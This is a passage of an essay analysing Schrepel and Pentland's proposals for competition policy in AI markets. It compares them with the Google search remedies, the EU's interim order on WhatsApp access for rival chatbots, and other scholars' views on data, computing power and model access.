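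- Schrepel and Pentland cite Japan as a country already following this path. Japan has had a broad copyright exception for data analysis since 2019, but that exception doesn't override privacy law, so it is a precedent for only half of the proposal.

### Rules that adjust automatically

Finally, Schrepel and Pentland want laws that change according to their measured effects. Lawmakers would choose a metric, set up a way to collect it and publish the thresholds at which a rule becomes stricter or looser. Suppose a law requires AI systems to cite their sources, to protect traffic to copyright holders' websites. Lawmakers would state how much traffic they want after a given period, monitor it and publish the data. If the law missed its target, they would repeal or strengthen it according to principles announced in advance.

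Traffic can fall for reasons unrelated to citations. If lawmakers aim to keep 90% of websites' traffic and only 80% remains after a year, the law has missed its target. But without the law, only 60% might have remained, in which case repeal would be a mistake. Strengthening it could also be a mistake if most of the remaining loss comes from people who are satisfied with the chatbot's answer and never click on a source. Schrepel and Pentland suggest comparing experiments in different parts of the world. This would help, but someone would have to judge whether the places were comparable, so the adjustment would no longer be automatic.

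The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computing threshold, but no published figure triggers a change automatically. Recital 111 calls for changes as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 requires the Commission to make them "when necessary".

The delay to the high-risk rules is a better argument for automatic adjustment. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of these rules were originally due to apply. If the Act had tied the deadline to the publication of technical standards, the deadline would have moved without new legislation. But companies would then have had no fixed date to prepare for.

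## Recommendations to competition authorities, and how the paper was received

Competition authorities can act on most of Schrepel and Pentland's advice under existing laws. The advice follows from the pair's view of how models improve. If a provider gets stronger mainly by gaining users, it can harm a rival most by keeping users away from that rival.

### Protecting access to users

Schrepel and Pentland want authorities to watch general public models first, because the feedback is strongest there. A provider that wins users illegally also gets their feedback and money, and keeps the resulting advantage after the illegal conduct stops. For ecosystem and personal models, they think letting small companies share costs would help more.

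They name three practices in particular:

- **Discrimination:** a platform gives some models better access to its users than others.
- **Exclusivity:** a contract stops a partner from offering competing models.
- **Tying:** customers get incentives not to switch models. (Competition lawyers usually use the word for making people take one product in order to get another.)

They also warn against making models less compatible with each other and against degrading the performance of rivals' models. They give low priority to conduct that affects a provider's existing users, access to large datasets, and prices. They think prices matter less because AI companies compete mainly through innovation.

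The recommendations pay too little attention to existing users. So many people already have a chatbot that a new provider must win many of its customers from rivals. If the leading provider makes it hard to export old conversations, it affects its own users and also keeps them from its rivals. Schrepel and Pentland even oppose data portability orders, which would let people take their conversations with them. Their opposition is especially odd for personal agents, because this data can be the main reason users stay.

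Schrepel and Pentland expect little from waiting for complaints, because users can't easily notice violations. They want the law to require automated audit trails from major providers. The software would continuously monitor a system's outputs and raise an alert when they leave a preset range. It might catch an assistant that keeps recommending its owner's other products, but not an exclusive contract, which leaves no trace in the model's answers. Complaints may work better than Schrepel and Pentland expect, since the main victims of exclusion are rival companies, and a company knows when a platform has cut it off. An authority investigating discrimination would learn more from records of response times and refusals for each business customer.

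Authorities should also punish harm to innovation severely, even when they find no other harm. If a leading provider bought a startup just to end its research, for example, prices and market shares might not change. Conversely, Schrepel and Pentland want authorities to consider excusing potentially anticompetitive conduct that helps innovation. This is riskier, because an exclusive contract brings in money and a provider can usually show that it spends some of that money on research. EU law already permits some restrictive agreements that promote technical progress, but only if the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Schrepel and Pentland set no such limits.

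### Unique data and data-sharing orders

When an authority finds a violation, Schrepel and Pentland want it to order access to users rather than data sharing. They justify this by referring back to their analysis of data, but that analysis claims both that the volume of data matters less and less and that access to unique datasets is "critical".

The difference between the volume and uniqueness of data only partly resolves the conflict. It explains why an authority needn't make the leader share more ordinary web text, but not why it shouldn't order the leader to share unique data, which rivals couldn't get otherwise.

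One possible defence is that a rival with access to users can collect unique data of its own. This works for data that people generate by using a product, such as their reactions to a chatbot's answers, but not for an archive like YouTube's. A new video site could win half of YouTube's viewers and still lack everything people posted on YouTube over the past two decades. Another defence is that companies will collect less data if they expect to have to share it. That is a good reason to make rivals pay for the data or to limit what they get, but not to rule out data-sharing orders altogether. It would be more consistent to prefer access to users in general and to order data sharing where rivals can't recreate the data.

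### A test for partnerships

By 2024, authorities in the UK, the US and the EU were examining partnerships between AI companies and large technology firms one at a time. The journal version of the paper offers a general test for these partnerships. An authority should find out what kind of increasing returns a deal produces and whether those returns improve the model. Schrepel explains the test in his Winter 2025 summary in the Network Law Review.

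| What the deal adds | Effect on the model | Schrepel's illustration | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer ecosystem | Improves it | More users attract applications, which attract more developers | Positive |
| Unique data | Improves it | The *New York Times* has more reason to deal with OpenAI than with a startup that has no users | Positive |
| Reputation | Typically none | GPT-4 didn't get much better because Apple integrated it | More likely negative |
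| Distribution | Little | Llama 3 didn't directly improve because Meta put it on Facebook | More likely negative |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which argued that more users meant better training and that distributing a model to billions of people would bring large returns. Schrepel now considers the learning that follows such an integration "too indirect and limited" to improve quality much.

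He may have gone too far. Meta's character chatbots resemble his example, and Nie and colleagues found that training them on recent conversations made them more engaging, though not necessarily better.

If Schrepel is right, authorities still have reasons to protect rivals' access to users, because users bring revenue, bargaining power with the owners of data, and developers. But authorities would have to look for different evidence of harm. A rival that lost a distribution deal would need to show that it lost income or developers, since the lost conversations wouldn't count for much. The ranking of the three types of model would also need a new basis. It rests largely on user feedback, and a provider of personal agents can benefit from revenue and developers just as a provider of general models can.

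The test is also too quick to treat a deal as probably harmful to competition because it doesn't improve the model. Suppose a phone maker puts an unknown startup's assistant on its home screen. The model doesn't improve, but a new competitor reaches millions of people, which was the goal in the 2023 paper. If the phone maker instead gives the market leader exclusive use of its customers' data, the leader's model improves and everyone else falls further behind, yet Schrepel's test favours this second deal. To avoid this, an authority would also have to consider whether the AI company is already ahead and whether its rivals can get similar terms.

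Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how much the test leaves out. As of 2024, according to Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Microsoft had reportedly invested more than $13 billion by 2023, OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft built OpenAI's models into Office and Bing. The money and computing power must have improved the models, although neither is among Schrepel's four examples. Office and Bing mainly added distribution. On balance, the deal probably passes the test, since it helped OpenAI build a serious competitor to Google's models.

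But Microsoft's chief executive also said that his company had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Stucke and Ezrachi conclude that Microsoft was in the stronger position. A partnership can therefore improve a model while leaving its developer dependent on a company that might otherwise have competed with it. An authority can't tell who controls what from the quality of the model, so it would need to examine control directly.

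### Google's search remedies

The American case against Google in search is a useful comparison because the court ordered both access to users and data sharing. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search, and decided on remedies in September 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025), the rise of generative AI as a possible threat to Google strongly influenced the remedies.

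MediaPost's *Google Barred From Exclusive Distribution, Must Share Data* reports that Google can't sign exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app for six years. FindLaw adds that Google can't secure a default position for more than a year at a time, or make partners bundle these products to get its other apps. These limits match Schrepel and Pentland's advice on exclusivity and tying. Judge Mehta included Gemini even though the case was about search, so Google can't use the same contracts to get ahead in chatbots.

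Mehta ordered Google to share data with rivals, which Schrepel and Pentland advise against. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* lists search index data and user-interaction data among what Google must make available. Mehta's reason, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Google dodges breakup in landmark antitrust ruling over its search engine*, was to "deny Google the fruits of its exclusionary acts".

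That reason fits the paper's economics better than the paper's own remedy does. If people's searches help a search engine improve, Google's exclusive contracts deprived rivals of both users and the improvements those users' searches would have brought. Gaining users now helps a rival improve only from now on, whereas shared interaction data can make up for some of what it missed. So when an authority intervenes late, access to users may not help rivals much without data sharing.

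Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android, and he let it keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Enforcers asked an appeals court to reverse the decision on revenue sharing, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states involved as arguing that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Schrepel and Pentland's list doesn't clearly cover such payments. A contract can steer most people to one product without being exclusive, and a startup can rarely outbid Google for a default.

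MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the verdict itself, arguing that competition on the merits never violates antitrust law. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the DOJ and Google asked the court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The European proceedings over WhatsApp are even closer to the paper's advice. In October 2025, Meta introduced terms for business users that excluded other companies' general-purpose AI assistants, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the European Commission, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity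 and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke through WhatsApp until January 2026.

The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and Meta then tried to resolve it by letting rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. In April 2026, the Commission provisionally found that the fee was equivalent to the ban, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access, as it announced in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). This interim measure is meant to prevent serious and irreparable harm while the Commission decides whether Meta broke the law. It lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, according to Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

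Meta announced an appeal. The Commission has since published the full decision, in which it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The Commission defended the order much as Schrepel and Pentland might have. A statement in EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU* calls WhatsApp "a key entry point to reach consumers" and says access lets AI companies "scale up". The order also came about five months after the ban took effect, whereas the remedies in the American case against Google came nearly five years after the case began.

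However, the case exposes some weaknesses in the paper's advice. The Commission provisionally found that Meta had dominated consumer messaging since at least January 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. The Commission didn't need to find that Meta dominated AI. An authority that watched only the most popular models might have focused on OpenAI and noticed Meta's conduct late. Authorities would do better to watch any company that controls an important route to users, whether or not its own model is successful.

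Prices also mattered more than Schrepel and Pentland expected. Ribera said that Meta's fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors". Authorities can reasonably ignore small differences in chatbot subscription prices, but a platform's high access fee can exclude rivals as effectively as a ban.

Meta complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. Meta has a point, because if more users do strengthen a model, free access may help ChatGPT, the leader, more than Luzia or Poke. Small assistants may still need WhatsApp more, since OpenAI can reach people through its own app. An authority following the paper's logic closely could require free access for small providers and let Meta charge large ones a reasonable fee.

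### Reception and competing views

The best-documented response to the paper is its publication in *Industrial and Corporate Change*. Schrepel has also developed the argument further with the partnership test. The Google and WhatsApp orders resemble the paper's advice, but that isn't evidence that Mehta or the Commission relied on it, because exclusive contracts and discriminatory access were standard antitrust concerns long before foundation models. The following works address the same problem and are useful here for their different answers, regardless of their authors' views of the paper.

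The OECD's secretariat puts more weight on what goes into a model. In *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2024), a background note for the organisation's competition committee, it wrote that having enough good data and computing power appeared vital for developers, and that it was too early to say how competition would develop.

Stucke and Ezrachi go further, worrying mainly about companies that hold power at several levels of the supply chain, from chips and cloud computing to models and the products people use. They cite estimates that Nvidia had 80% of the market for specialised AI chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67% of cloud infrastructure in 2021. Developers who couldn't get enough chips took investment from the large technology companies and spent it on those companies' cloud services. A developer with perfect access to users could still depend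 on a competitor for computing power, a possibility that Schrepel and Pentland's enforcement advice doesn't mention.

Stucke and Ezrachi do believe in a feedback loop, but one that operates through developers. When a company builds an application on somebody else's model, its customers' requests go to the model's provider, which can use them to improve the model. This attracts more developers and makes switching harder. Stucke and Ezrachi also distrust openness. They compare large platforms to a Venus flytrap, which attracts insects with sweet sap and then closes. Their example is Android, which Google offered openly until it ran on about three quarters of mobile devices. Google then required phone makers to install its search engine and browser if they wanted its app store.

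If they are right, antitrust exemptions for "open access" companies would help those companies become dominant before closing their models. Meta's switch to a closed model in 2026 gives their view some support, though Meta had not first dominated the market for models. The OECD's 2026 count of eight leading developers is evidence against their view, but it doesn't show how independent those companies are. Google and Amazon, for example, had invested more than $2 billion and $4 billion respectively in Anthropic.

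Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want application developers to have access to models, whereas Schrepel and Pentland want model providers to have access to users. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that customers paid over $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the supply while also selling their own applications.

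Ramzanali and Wheeler's main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that ran on several models. Anthropic cut off its access to Claude in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid such a cutoff. They want the law to ban unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, as it has for railways and telephone companies, and to stop providers from using their customers' data to copy those customers' products.

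This would fill a gap in Schrepel and Pentland's advice. A provider that slows down a competing application isn't necessarily keeping a rival *model* from its users, so an authority that followed the advice might overlook it. But the comparison with railways is weak. A farmer with one railway line nearby had no alternative, whereas Windsurf could use other models, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. Anthropic also had an understandable reason not to supply a company that its main competitor might soon own. A duty to supply is easier to justify where a developer has built its product around one model and can't replace it quickly, or where all the leading providers refuse to supply it.

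Ramzanali and Wheeler think the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for large platforms, already contains the right principles. The Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) also argues for advance rules, but for a reason closer to Schrepel and Pentland's. It places the greatest risk of lock-in and exclusion near the consumer, particularly where phone makers build models and agents into their operating systems. Without such rules, a company whose assistant loses its place on a phone has to persuade an authority to open a case, and may run out of money before the authority decides.
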